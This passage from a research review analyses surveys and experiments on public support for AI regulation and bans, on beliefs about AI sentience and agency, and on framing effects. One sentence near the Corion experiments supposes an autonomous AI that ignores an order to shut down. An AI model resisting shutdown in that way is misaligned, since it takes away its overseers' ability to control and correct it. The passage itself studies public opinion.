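The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk, people who found its consequences unpredictable and people who expected it to affect them badly. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted all three results before collecting the data. The result for unpredictability is the best evidence so far that unknown risk matters for AI, but they compared the groups without holding perceived risk fixed, so the people who found AI unpredictable may have preferred safety because they also thought AI was dangerous. Unpredictability had a slightly negative correlation with general support for regulation (−0.07). Some people who find AI unpredictable may doubt that anyone can regulate it.

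Education and income both predicted more agreement that AI needs regulation, but safety had less effect on the choices of people with high social position. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The effect of safety on choices was 8.5 points smaller in the first group. Some people in that group may want regulation because it gives businesses clear rules.

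Knowledge of AI followed a similar pattern. People who answered all three factual questions correctly supported regulation more and preferred government over firms more strongly, but their preference for safety was about the same as everyone else's.

### How the countries differ

The table gives average agreement that AI requires regulation, followed by the effects of the three features in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the second option, and brackets again mark effects that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

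| Country | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.5 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| US | 5.4 | 17 | 3 | (0) |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14 | (−3) | 7 |
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 4.8 | (3) | (2) | 5 |
| China | 5.6 | (1) | 10 | −4 |

Respondents in China agreed most that AI needs regulation, yet they had almost no preference for safety and by far the strongest preference for government. Many may think of regulation as the state directing an industry, which could include making it grow faster. Their high average may also partly reflect how they use rating scales, since they rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did.

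Optimism about AI could explain why safety mattered so little in China, because across the whole sample, people who see less risk have a weaker preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India also care more about growth. Careless answers may have reduced the effect of safety in India, where 53% failed the attention check, but not in China, where only 31% did. The preference for safety is just short of statistical significance in both countries, but is significant in both without the survey weights.

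The researchers also suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to self-regulation because their governments are less well equipped to control AI, and that Americans and Chinese are less keen on international rules because their countries lead the AI race. Both suggestions are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them, since the countries also differ in wealth, type of government and much else.

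The kind of AI made less difference than the country. The preference for safety was between 12 and 14 points for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People preferred government to firms for policing and warfare but had no clear preference between them for workplace AI. Their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare (5 points).

### From fear to an opinion about the rules

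In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Andrea Cremaschi, Dae-Jin Lee and Manuele Leonelli used a Bayesian network to model how the predictors depend on one another, which a regression doesn't do. Their data came from a telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the polling firm Forsa carried out for the German government in June 2023.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which an arrow connects two variables if one depends directly on the other. Each variable also has a table of probabilities, which depend only on the variables whose arrows point to it. Consider three variables in the German network: fear that AI will become uncontrollable, opinion of the European Union's AI rules, and support for legal requirements on AI. If arrows run from fear to opinion and from opinion to support, the probability of any combination of answers is

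P(fear, opinion, support) = P(fear) × P(opinion | fear) × P(support | opinion)

where the vertical bar means "given". The last term doesn't mention fear because, in this model, fear affects support only by changing what people think of the EU's rules.

A computer searched for the diagram that best fitted the data, repeated the search on 2,000 random resamples of the respondents, and kept the connections that recurred often enough. The researchers assumed in advance that opinions about AI couldn't influence a person's age, education or voting intention, so the directions of the arrows partly reflect their assumptions. Like a regression, the model can't establish what causes what.

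In the network, fear of AI strongly predicted people's opinion of the EU's rules. Among those who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% said the rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Opinion of the rules in turn predicted whether people wanted any legal requirements on AI. Of those who found the rules not strict enough, 93% wanted such requirements, compared with 92% of those who found them appropriate and 73% of those who found them too strict.

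Combining the two steps gives a probability of supporting legal requirements of about 91% for the most fearful people and 88% for the least fearful. Fear makes very little difference to whether people want rules, although it makes a big difference to how strict they want them to be. One reason is that 90% of the sample wanted legal requirements, which left little variation to explain.

Opinion of the EU's rules was the best predictor of support for legal requirements, but this is less informative than it sounds because someone who thinks the proposed rules are too strict is already expressing some opposition to regulation. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU's plans, which were still under negotiation, but 92% gave an opinion of them. Many of those opinions probably reflected how strict people wanted AI rules to be in general.

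Cremaschi and colleagues also report that people's opinion of the EU's rules accounts for 33% of the variance in support. That figure seems far too high. Applying their formula to the probabilities they publish gives less than 5%, because only the 11% of people who found the rules too strict differ much from the average. The same calculation gives about 2% each for voting intention and for having recently seen something about AI in the media, so the order of the three predictors stays the same.

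The answer that the EU's proposed rules were "not strict enough" is a better measure of support for strict regulation than support for legal requirements. The proposal already banned some uses of AI, so people who gave this answer wanted to go further than those bans. Fear of losing control was by far the best predictor of opinions about the rules, and voting intention barely predicted them. This is consistent with the American finding that perceived risk predicts support for bans much better than ideology does.

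### Where political orientation matters

Voting intention predicted whether Germans wanted any legal requirements for AI. Support was 94% among people who intended to vote for the left, 88% among those who intended to vote for the right, and 84% among everyone else, including non-voters.

Cremaschi and colleagues then built separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity, including those who said "both" in each. In the risk network, an arrow ran from voting intention to support for legal requirements, which 95% of the left and 87% of the right favoured. The opportunity network had no such arrow. They conclude that worried people think about regulation more politically, while optimists judge the content of the rules.

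This makes sense, because people who see a danger have to decide whether government should deal with it, and left and right usually disagree about that. Optimists see less of a problem to solve. But the missing arrow is only weak evidence that politics doesn't matter among optimists. The opportunity network used fewer than 900 people, nearly all of whom probably wanted legal requirements, so it could easily have missed a real political gap. The researchers didn't test whether the gap differed between the two groups.

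Political views may matter more when a rule is coercive. *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2023) surveyed 1,025 German adults online before the release of ChatGPT. It asked how government should regulate the transparency and energy use of AI assistants. The study defined "soft" regulation as information, labels and positive incentives. Its "hard" category grouped bans with legal standards and negative incentives, so it includes measures that this report counts as soft.

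Respondents supported both soft and hard regulation, but preferred soft regulation (3.9 out of 5 for transparency and 3.8 for energy use, against 3.5 and 3.6 for hard regulation). People who favoured free markets were less supportive of hard regulation but no less supportive of soft regulation. The link with hard regulation was weak, partly because the researchers also controlled for concern about the environment. When they removed that control, free-market views predicted opposition to hard regulation more clearly and also predicted opposition to soft regulation. If people's economic views influence how much they worry about the environment, the main model leaves out part of the effect of ideology.

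Concern for future generations and their environment was the best predictor of support for rules on energy use, as expected, but also of support for rules on transparency. König and colleagues think people worry about AI's long-term effects on society as a whole. However, they didn't measure perceived AI risk, so concern for the future may have been a proxy for it.

They did measure technophobia, a fear of technology in general. The only control variables they mention as related to support are political interest and gender, and only for soft regulation. Technophobia therefore apparently did little to predict support for hard regulation. This is some evidence that general perceptions of technology risk don't explain that support, although AI assistants are among the least frightening kinds of AI.

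Political identity can also matter for what people want from AI systems themselves. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans in March 2024. Respondents rated how important four reasons for adjusting an AI's output were to them when choosing an AI service: accuracy, preventing harmful content, reducing bias, and promoting positive social values.

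Supporters of the Green Party in Germany and the Democratic Party in the US rated all four reasons as more important than other people did, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. This held after the researchers controlled for left-right orientation, gender, age, education, AI use and support for free speech. Most of the evidence comes from Germany. When the two countries were analyzed separately, Green supporters' ratings were 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than other people's, and the difference was statistically significant for all four reasons. For Democratic supporters, the difference was significant only for promoting social values.

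The difference may come more from the statistical model than from the parties, because controlling for ideology probably removes much more of the party gap in the US than in Germany. Democrats were 47% of the American sample, while Greens were only 15% of the German sample and differ from other left-wing voters.

Very conservative Americans rated reducing bias about 0.7 points less important than very liberal Americans did, but the two groups didn't clearly differ on preventing harmful content. This may be because deciding what counts as bias involves a judgment about fairness, on which left and right disagree, while few people of any party want AI to help someone build a weapon. The gap between American women and men on preventing harmful content was also 0.7 points, much larger than any party gap. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked what people want when choosing a service, so their results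 don't show whether anyone wants government to require these features.

It is unclear why left-right ideology did not predict support for regulation in the seven-country survey. Control variables can't be the reason, because ideology's correlation with support was only 0.02 before any adjustment. Timing doesn't explain it well either, since political differences appeared in German surveys both before and after the release of ChatGPT.

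Wording is a better explanation, because people can agree that AI "requires regulation" without accepting any particular cost for business or idea of fairness. The surveys also measured political views differently. Lundgren and Tallberg averaged answers to three questions about income equality, public ownership and whether government should provide for people, while Cremaschi and colleagues used voting intention, which can also reflect views on issues such as the environment.

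The gap between left and right was about 0.23 standard deviations in Germany, compared with 0.08 in the pooled survey. Differences between countries may also help explain this. If the left wanted more regulation in Germany and less in another country, pooling the two would hide both differences. Lundgren and Tallberg have 2,010 German respondents, so they could check whether the larger gap reappears among them. If it doesn't, differences between countries can't be the explanation.

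None of these analyses tests cultural cognition theory's prediction that the political gap is wider among well-informed people. The seven-country survey measured both knowledge and ideology, so researchers could also use its data to test this.

### Why trust in government gives different results

In the 2023 American survey, trust in government predicted more support for slowdowns and bans once the researchers controlled for other kinds of trust. Neither Lundgren and Tallberg nor König and colleagues found a clear relation between trust in government and support for regulation.

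The results probably differ mainly because the surveys measured different things. The American scale combined trust in government with belief in its power to regulate AI, whereas König and colleagues measured them separately. They found that trust in government and parliament did not predict support for regulation, but people who thought the political parties were competent to regulate AI were more supportive of soft regulation. Believing that government can regulate AI therefore seems to matter more than trusting it.

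In Germany, even perceived competence didn't predict support for hard regulation, although people who thought the parties were more competent also expected hard regulation to work better. A government that seems competent may gain support for labels and incentives but not for bans.

The results also depend on the control variables. In the American survey, trust in companies helped to hide the positive relation between trust in government and support for regulation until the researchers adjusted for it. Trust in companies couldn't have this effect in the seven-country survey because it hardly correlated with support for regulation (0.04), although its correlation with trust in government (0.44) was almost as strong as in the American survey.

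The results also conflict less than they appear to. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimate for trust in government was positive, with a margin of error running from slightly below zero to almost 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. A small effect like that of the American trust question alone could fall within that range.

Differences between countries and dates are harder to rule out. Trusting the government means something different in China than in Brazil, and in the US its meaning depends on who is president. As with ideology, opposite relationships in different countries could cancel out.

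The conjoint experiment suggests that trust affects who people want to make the rules more than whether they want rules. People who trusted their government had a stronger preference for government over firms, while those who trusted technology companies preferred government only slightly. Similarly, König and colleagues found that Germans who trusted technology companies were more supportive of soft regulation, which relies on companies to cooperate, but neither more nor less supportive of hard regulation.

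## Surveys and experiments on belief in AI agency and sentience

The regression studies compared fear, trust and politics, but left out what people believe AI is. Someone who thinks AI has its own goals might fear it more and want it banned, while someone who thinks it has feelings might want it banned, protected or both. So far, neither belief seems to make much difference to support for bans. In surveys, people who attribute more of a mind to AI support bans slightly less. In experiments, people who read about an autonomous AI see more danger in AI generally but don't clearly support bans more, and reading about a sentient AI has had inconsistent effects.

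### How many people see a mind in AI

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) compared the main AIMS surveys of late 2021 and spring 2023, in which 1,232 and 1,169 US adults, respectively, answered the same questions. Between the two surveys, a Google engineer argued publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The first four rows of the table show average ratings of current AI from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much). The other rows show the share of respondents who agreed, excluding those with no opinion.

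| Belief or policy | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI thinks analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 |
| AI is rational | 51.4 | 53.8 |
| AI experiences emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| AI has feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| AI may harm me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| AI may harm people in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| AI may harm future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| Global ban on developing sentient AI | 57.7% | 61.5% |

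All these changes are statistically significant except the last, which is borderline.

Far fewer people call AI sentient. In 2023, 19% said that some existing AI was sentient and 39% weren't sure, about the same as in 2021. Adults aged 35 or under were more likely to say that some AI was sentient (26%) than those 55 or over (11%).

People also see more agency than feeling in language models. In the 2023 supplement, they gave these models average scores of 44 for seeking power, 43 for having their own motivations and 42 for deciding their own goals, but only 32 for having feelings.

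Averages like these can hide a minority with strong beliefs. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a May 2024 survey, members of the public estimated the chance that AI already had subjective experience, meaning it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Half said 5% or less, but the average was 16% because some people thought it much more likely.

Newer surveys could easily produce different results. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the public's ideas about AI as still highly fluid, but warns that they may soon become fixed.

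### Why people who see a mind feel less threatened

Perceiving a mind in AI and fearing AI don't go together, which suggests that the perception doesn't cause the fear. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) combined the two main AIMS surveys and measured the correlations between people's attitudes. Its ban scale averages support for global bans on developing AI-enhanced humans, robot-human hybrids and sentient AI.

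| Attitude or characteristic | Correlation with perceived threat | Correlation with support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing a mind to current AI | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Seeing machines as human-like | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Believing that artificial beings have a spirit | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Exposure to AI | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Conservatism | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Perceived threat | – | 0.47 |

With 2,401 people, even the smallest of these correlations is unlikely to be due to chance, but mind perception accounts for only about 1% of the variance in support for bans, compared with 22% for perceived threat. The published correlations imply that a regression including both would give coefficients of about −0.05 for mind perception and 0.46 for perceived threat. More than half of the small relation between mind perception and support for bans therefore overlaps with perceived threat.

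People who see a mind in AI feel safer, likely in part because both attitudes reflect how much a person likes AI. In the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who attributed more of a mind to language models also trusted AI more and felt more admiration, excitement and other positive emotions towards it. Mind perception also correlates at 0.40 with exposure to AI in the main surveys. Enthusiasts who talk to a chatbot every day may well come to see it as both intelligent and harmless.

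The survey questions may also partly explain the negative correlation between attributing mind to AI and seeing it as a threat. The supplement's index of mind in language models averages 14 capacities, including being friendly with humans, upholding human values and maintaining goals that are safe for humans. Crediting a chatbot with these three is close to saying that it is safe. The scale in the main surveys avoids this problem because it covers only emotions, feelings, analytical thinking and rationality. It still correlates negatively with threat.

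But neither scale measures perceived agency well, because the main scale leaves out goals and motivations and the supplement's index mixes them with friendliness. A fairer test of the theory that perceived agency causes fear would be to correlate support for bans with the supplement's questions about goals, motivations and power-seeking, leaving out the other 11 capacities.

Between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to attribute slightly more of a mind to AI and to feel more threatened by it, despite the negative correlation between the two. Events like the release of ChatGPT can raise both beliefs across the whole population, so the correlation is not a sound basis for predicting that fear will fall as AI comes to seem more human.

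### Protecting AI and banning it

In the main 2023 survey, 76% of respondents agreed that torturing sentient AI is wrong, 71% that sentient AI deserves respect and 38% that it should have legal rights. In the supplement, the same statements appeared without the word "sentient", and agreement was lower, at 61%, 56% and 27%. The wording probably accounts for much of the difference, but some of it may have come from the supplement's earlier questions about AI's dangers.

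Concern about AI suffering has led the philosopher Thomas Metzinger to argue for a moratorium on research that might create it. In the supplement, however, members of the public who were more concerned about how AI is treated tended to be less supportive of bans on developing it and to see less risk in it. Pauketat and colleagues call this a potential trade-off and worry that publicity about AI's dangers could make people care less about its welfare.

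The direction of these associations changes when the law would protect AI. Support for a "bill of rights" for sentient AI was higher among people who attributed more of a mind to language models and lower among people who saw more risk. This is roughly what theories of mind perception predict, although attributing a mind includes more than attributing feelings.

Some laws that protect AI are also strict, because they prohibit a use of it. Anthis and colleagues found that 48% of people with an opinion supported a global ban on using sentient AI for labour without its consent, and 49% supported a similar ban on using it in medical experiments. Belief in AI minds might predict both support for these bans and opposition to a ban on building sentient AI.

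### Who would regulate or ban AI that has experiences

The 2024 survey on subjective experience covered 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Each person saw seven statements, randomly chosen from fourteen, about AI systems with subjective experience, so about 380 members of the public and 260 researchers judged each one. The remaining respondents in each row chose "neither" or "don't know".

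| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% | 4% | 68% | 20% |
| Governments should pass regulation now | 66% | 17% | 41% | 40% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% | 14% | 46% | 25% |
| Governments should discourage it | 41% | 27% | 24% | 55% |
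| Developers should never build it | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
| Governments should ban it | 31% | 41% | 15% | 66% |

The public was more cautious than the researchers on every item but still preferred soft regulation to strict regulation. Nearly twice as many people thought such systems would be especially dangerous as wanted a ban. 41% thought developers should never build them, ten points more than the share who wanted a government ban. Some people evidently think building such a system would be wrong but don't want a law against it.

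The 31% is about half the 61.5% who supported a global ban on sentient AI in the main AIMS survey a year earlier. Part of the gap arises because AIMS leaves out people with no opinion, and doing the same here raises the 31% to 43%. The alternatives probably matter too. Respondents in 2024 could see milder measures, such as regulation or discouragement, in the same list, whereas AIMS placed the ban on sentient AI next to bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. Support for the AIMS ban also rose to 69.5% in the supplement, weeks after the main survey, when most of the surrounding questions were about safety. Support for a ban therefore seems to depend heavily on the neighbouring questions, which suggests that people's opinions on it aren't very firm.

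People on the political right were less supportive of regulating such systems, while religious people were more supportive of banning them, perhaps because they object to creating a mind at all. Low religiosity in the public sample could also help explain the low support for a ban, since a third of respondents chose the lowest point on a seven-point scale of religiosity. These regressions were exploratory and used only a few hundred people per statement, so their results are best treated as hypotheses to test.

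In the AIMS data, exposure to AI correlated only very weakly with opposition to bans (the −0.08 in the table above), although people who use AI a lot might be reluctant to lose it. Exposed people did, however, attribute considerably more of a mind to AI.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* acknowledges that the survey can't show whether people who want regulation are trying to protect humans from these systems or to protect the systems themselves. The public was less united about protecting AI: 43% agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience for its own sake and 32% disagreed, while 91% agreed that it should do so for animals.

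### Four experiments with an assistant named Corion

Surveys can't separate the effect of believing in AI minds from the effect of liking AI. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with four vignette experiments on 2,702 US adults. They randomly assigned each participant a description of an AI, so enthusiasts and sceptics were equally likely to read each description.

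Every description featured Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. The researchers first ran three pilot studies to learn what people think autonomy and sentience mean. Participants associated autonomy with independence, decision-making and control, and sentience mainly with feeling, thinking and awareness.

In **Experiment 1**, 254 people read about either an autonomous or a non-autonomous Corion. The autonomous Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts independently of others. For example, after a cool breeze lowers the room's temperature, Corion switches itself on, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stays off until someone turns it on. Both groups then read about a working day on which Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work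 overtime.

Participants rated Corion's mind, autonomy and sentience. They also answered questions about AI in general, including how harmful it may be, whether it deserves moral consideration, and whether they supported the three global bans from the main AIMS surveys.

The researchers report most effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The standard deviation was about 1.7 points, so d was 0.28. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read about the autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect.

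Support for bans rose less (d = 0.12), and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The margin of error ran from a 0.24-point fall to a 0.71-point rise, so the effect could have been as large as the one on perceived harm.

**Experiment 2** varied sentience instead, with 256 new participants. The sentient Corion had a wide range of moods and emotions and felt "intense pleasure" when the cool breeze arrived, while the other version felt nothing. This time, sentience increased both perceived harm (d = 0.32) and support for bans (d = 0.30).

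**Experiment 3** combined the two descriptions, so that each of 741 people read about a Corion that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy again raised perceived harm but not support for bans. Sentience no longer affected perceived harm and now lowered support for bans.

The researchers suspected that labelling autonomy and sentience separately had confused people who think of them as one thing. In Experiment 4 they removed the labels and doubled the sample to 1,451. The autonomy description still raised perceived harm, but neither description affected support for bans.

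The table summarizes the results. For Experiments 3 and 4, the values of d are calculated from the published test statistics, and brackets mark effects that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Experiment | Description | Effect on perceived harm (d) | Effect on support for bans (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | 0.28 | (0.12) |
| 2 | Sentient | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Autonomous | 0.24 | (under 0.1) |
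| 3 | Sentient | (under 0.1) | −0.15 |
| 4 | Autonomous | 0.11 | (under 0.1) |
| 4 | Sentient | (under 0.1) | (under 0.1) |

Experiment 4 deserves the most weight because it was the largest. Its margin of error is about ±0.1, so any average effect on support for these bans is very small at most.

Pauketat and colleagues also combined all four experiments in a meta-analysis, which found that sentience had a larger average effect (d = 0.90) than autonomy (d = 0.70). These averages pool all seven outcomes and are high mainly because the descriptions had very large effects on how people saw Corion's own mind, so they aren't estimates of effects on policy views. When we average only the results for bans, weighted by sample size, the effects of both autonomy and sentience are close to zero.

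### Why sentience had inconsistent effects

In Experiment 2, people who read that Corion was sentient rated its autonomy 37 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who read about a Corion without feelings, although nobody had told them it was autonomous. In Experiments 3 and 4, every participant also read whether Corion was autonomous, so they had much less to infer, and sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful. The researchers therefore suggest that sentience frightens people when they assume it includes autonomy.

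This explanation fits the results for perceived harm fairly well. In Experiment 1, a 63-point rise in perceived autonomy was accompanied by a rise in perceived harm of d = 0.28, so a 37-point rise should produce a d of about 0.16, half of what Experiment 2 found. The explanation fits support for bans less well, because autonomy never clearly raised that support.

The researchers also suggest that the news had changed by the time they ran Experiment 3, after the release of ChatGPT. That is possible, but they can no longer test it.

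Chance is also a plausible explanation for these differences. If sentience had the same true effect in all three experiments, results this far apart would occur less than 1% of the time. But that figure overstates the evidence against chance, because support for bans stands out only for having varied the most among several outcomes. The rise in Experiment 2 and the fall in Experiment 3 were only moderately significant, and the largest study found no effect.

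### How far the experiments can be compared with surveys

When two groups are the same size, a d of 0.30 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15. The correlation between perceived threat and support for bans is 0.47, but there are several reasons not to conclude from this that threat matters three times as much.

The size of an experimental effect depends on how much the descriptions differ, and here one Corion had "unlimited sensing capacities" while the other had none. In Experiment 2, the sentient description raised ratings of Corion's mind by about 45 points, nearly twice the standard deviation of mind perception in the main AIMS surveys. If that rise produced the whole effect on bans, an increase of one standard deviation in mind perception raises support by about 0.16 standard deviations. This estimate uses the most favourable of the three results for sentience. By comparison,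 perceived risk had a coefficient of 0.59 for bans in the American regression.

That coefficient may exaggerate the effect of perceived risk, which was not randomly assigned. Participants' ratings of Corion also differ from their beliefs about AI in general, since someone can accept that a fictional assistant has feelings and still think ChatGPT has none.

Participants also read only a brief description of Corion and answered straight away, whereas someone who has believed for years that AI is sentient may have argued about it with friends, joined a campaign or grown attached to a chatbot. The experiments show how new information affects the average person, which is useful for judging how a news story might change opinion. They don't show how much lasting differences in belief explain who supports a ban today.

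The study also tested only one assistant, Corion, which was sympathetic. Corion did office work, harmed nobody and suffered under an unfair boss. An autonomous system that controlled weapons or ignored an order to shut down might have produced much more fear. The participants came from an online panel and were somewhat liberal on average, while the AIMS samples were close to the political centre.

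The ban scale is probably the biggest weakness. One of its three statements is about developing sentience in AI, so reading about a sentient assistant might affect the answer simply because the topic is the same. The researchers got consistent results when they repeated their analysis without that statement, but the other two propose bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, which have very little to do with an office assistant. None of the three bans would stop a company from building an AI that sets its own goals, so participants who were alarmed by the autonomous Corion had no good way to express it on this scale.

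An experiment that Jakub Złotowski and colleagues reported in 2017 supports this suspicion. Describing robots as autonomous made people see them as more of a threat to human safety, resources, identity and uniqueness. According to Pauketat and colleagues, it also increased support for halting robotics research. In that experiment the policy matched the description, because people read about robots and then judged research on robots. But physical robots may be more frightening than software, so the comparison doesn't prove that the ban scale is to blame. An experiment could test this by describing an autonomous AI and then asking about a ban on building one.

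### Does belief in AI minds work through fear?

In theory, perceived agency leads to fear, which leads to support for restrictions. The experiments give good support for the first step. Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three tests, though by less each time.

It is less clear whether perceived harm leads people to support bans. Within each experiment, people who saw more harm supported bans more, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.58. But autonomy raised perceived harm without clearly raising support for bans. This could mean that perceived harm doesn't cause support for bans and that both come from something else, such as a general dislike of AI.

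But the effect could also have been too small to detect. If perceived harm causes support for bans, and the correlations measure its full effect, then multiplying them by the effect of autonomy on perceived harm gives an expected rise in support of 0.14 standard deviations in Experiment 1, 0.11 in Experiment 3 and 0.06 in Experiment 4. Experiment 1 found a rise of 0.12. Experiment 4 could easily miss an effect of 0.06, even with 1,451 people. Together, the three results are a little lower than predicted, but not by enough to reject the theory. A description that frightened people much more would be a better test.

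Moral concern might also cancel some of the effect of fear. In all three experiments, autonomy made people more willing to agree that AI deserves respect and protection (d = 0.44, 0.22 and 0.24), and people with such views may be reluctant to ban AI. In the AIMS data, people who thought advocacy for AI rights would be necessary in a future with sentient AI were slightly less supportive of bans, with a correlation of −0.14. If this relationship is causal, moral concern would have lowered support for bans by roughly 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations in the three experiments, cancelling a third to a half of the predicted rise.

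The same reasoning fits sentience quite well. In Experiment 3, the sentient description increased moral concern (d = 0.41) but not fear, and support for bans fell. In Experiment 4, it again increased moral concern (d = 0.28) but not fear, and the predicted fall in support is far too small to detect. However, nobody predicted this pattern. The researchers expected sentience to increase perceived threat, and the estimate for moral concern comes from a different survey and a different question. To test whether sympathy for AI makes people less willing to restrict it, an experiment would need to ask about protecting AI, banning its development and shutting down existing systems, and report each answer separately.

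## Experiments with arguments, framing and party endorsements

Describing an AI assistant as autonomous or sentient made little difference to support for bans. Other randomized experiments have used material closer to what people see in the news, such as headlines about extinction, reports of job losses and stories of dishonest campaigning. The clearest result comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024), where examples of AI deception raised support for halting powerful AI from 29% to 38%. There is much less evidence on parties. No published experiment seems to have told people where Trump or a party stands on an AI rule and then measured whether they changed their minds about it.

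### Headlines about extinction

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

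Each group of participants read five headlines with short lead texts about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years and how much impact they would have.

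The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. Brackets therefore mark effects that are not statistically distinguishable from zero after adjusting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
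|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 0.28 | – | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 0.18 | – | (0.12) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | (0.36) | (0.07) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | (−0.42) | (0.11) |

The only sign that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the third. In the first experiment, the existential headlines made AI seem more capable of immediate harm too. In the third experiment, every group still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

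A factor analysis separated existential risks from immediate ones. The perceived-risk scale in the American regression combined extinction with other harms, so the result can't show which kind of fear predicts support for a ban.

Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI governance in the second experiment, but their article reports only the effects on perceived risk. If ratings of existential harm have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the headlines raised them by about 0.2 standard deviations. Multiplying that by 0.59, the coefficient for perceived risk in the American regression, gives a rough estimate of the rise in support for bans, about 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. This estimate assumes the whole coefficient is causal, so it is probably an upper limit for a few headlines. The effect on perceived risk is also uncertain, since on a ten-point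 version of the same question it was only 0.31 points and no longer significant after the adjustment.

### From an example of misuse to a ban

Jungherr and colleagues measured support for strict regulation. In June 2024 they recruited 1,985 Americans and gave three groups examples of election campaigns using AI, either to deceive voters, to run their own operations or to reach voters. A control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether they agreed that nobody should build or use powerful AI for now, and that all such work should stop at once.

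The nine-point rise after the deception text has a margin of error of about six points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 3 to 15 points. This is a small effect, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2. Being in the deception group rather than the control group would explain less than 1% of the variance in support for a halt. A nine-point shift in public opinion could still matter a great deal to a legislator.

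A law against campaign deepfakes would address most of the examples participants read, yet more participants came to support a much broader measure, halting powerful AI altogether. They also became more supportive of oversight of AI in elections and of putting safety before innovation. Participants could back all of these at once, so the experiment doesn't show that they would choose a halt over a narrower law.

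It also doesn't show that perceived risk was the reason. People who read about deception were more worried than those who read about the other uses. But they were also more likely to think that campaigns had broken the rules of fair politics, and they felt less in control of their own lives (lack of control is part of dread). Any of these could have raised support for a halt. To separate the explanations, researchers would need a text that makes AI seem dangerous without making anyone seem dishonest.

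### Jobs and the environment

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested whether people want AI regulated to protect their own work. One group read news about how technology will affect people in routine jobs, and another read about white-collar jobs. Heinrich and Witko expected both texts to raise support for regulation compared with a placebo, especially among people who did the kind of job described. The news made only a modest difference on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the expected way.

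The more knowledgeable participants may have found the news more believable, or seen more easily what it meant for their own work. But the researchers randomly assigned only the news, so another difference, such as education, could explain the stronger reaction. The result partly fits cultural cognition theory, which predicts that informed people will react most to new information but will divide by political values rather than occupation.

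Self-interest may also be a weak motive while most people feel secure. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 voters for the Institute for Family Studies, a US think tank. In it, 47% weren't worried at all about AI taking their job within two years, and 27% were fairly or very worried. People can still care about what happens to other workers. *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, a conference paper by Heinrich, Archer and Witko, presents two linked survey experiments. According to the rest of its title, workers' fate shapes policy views.

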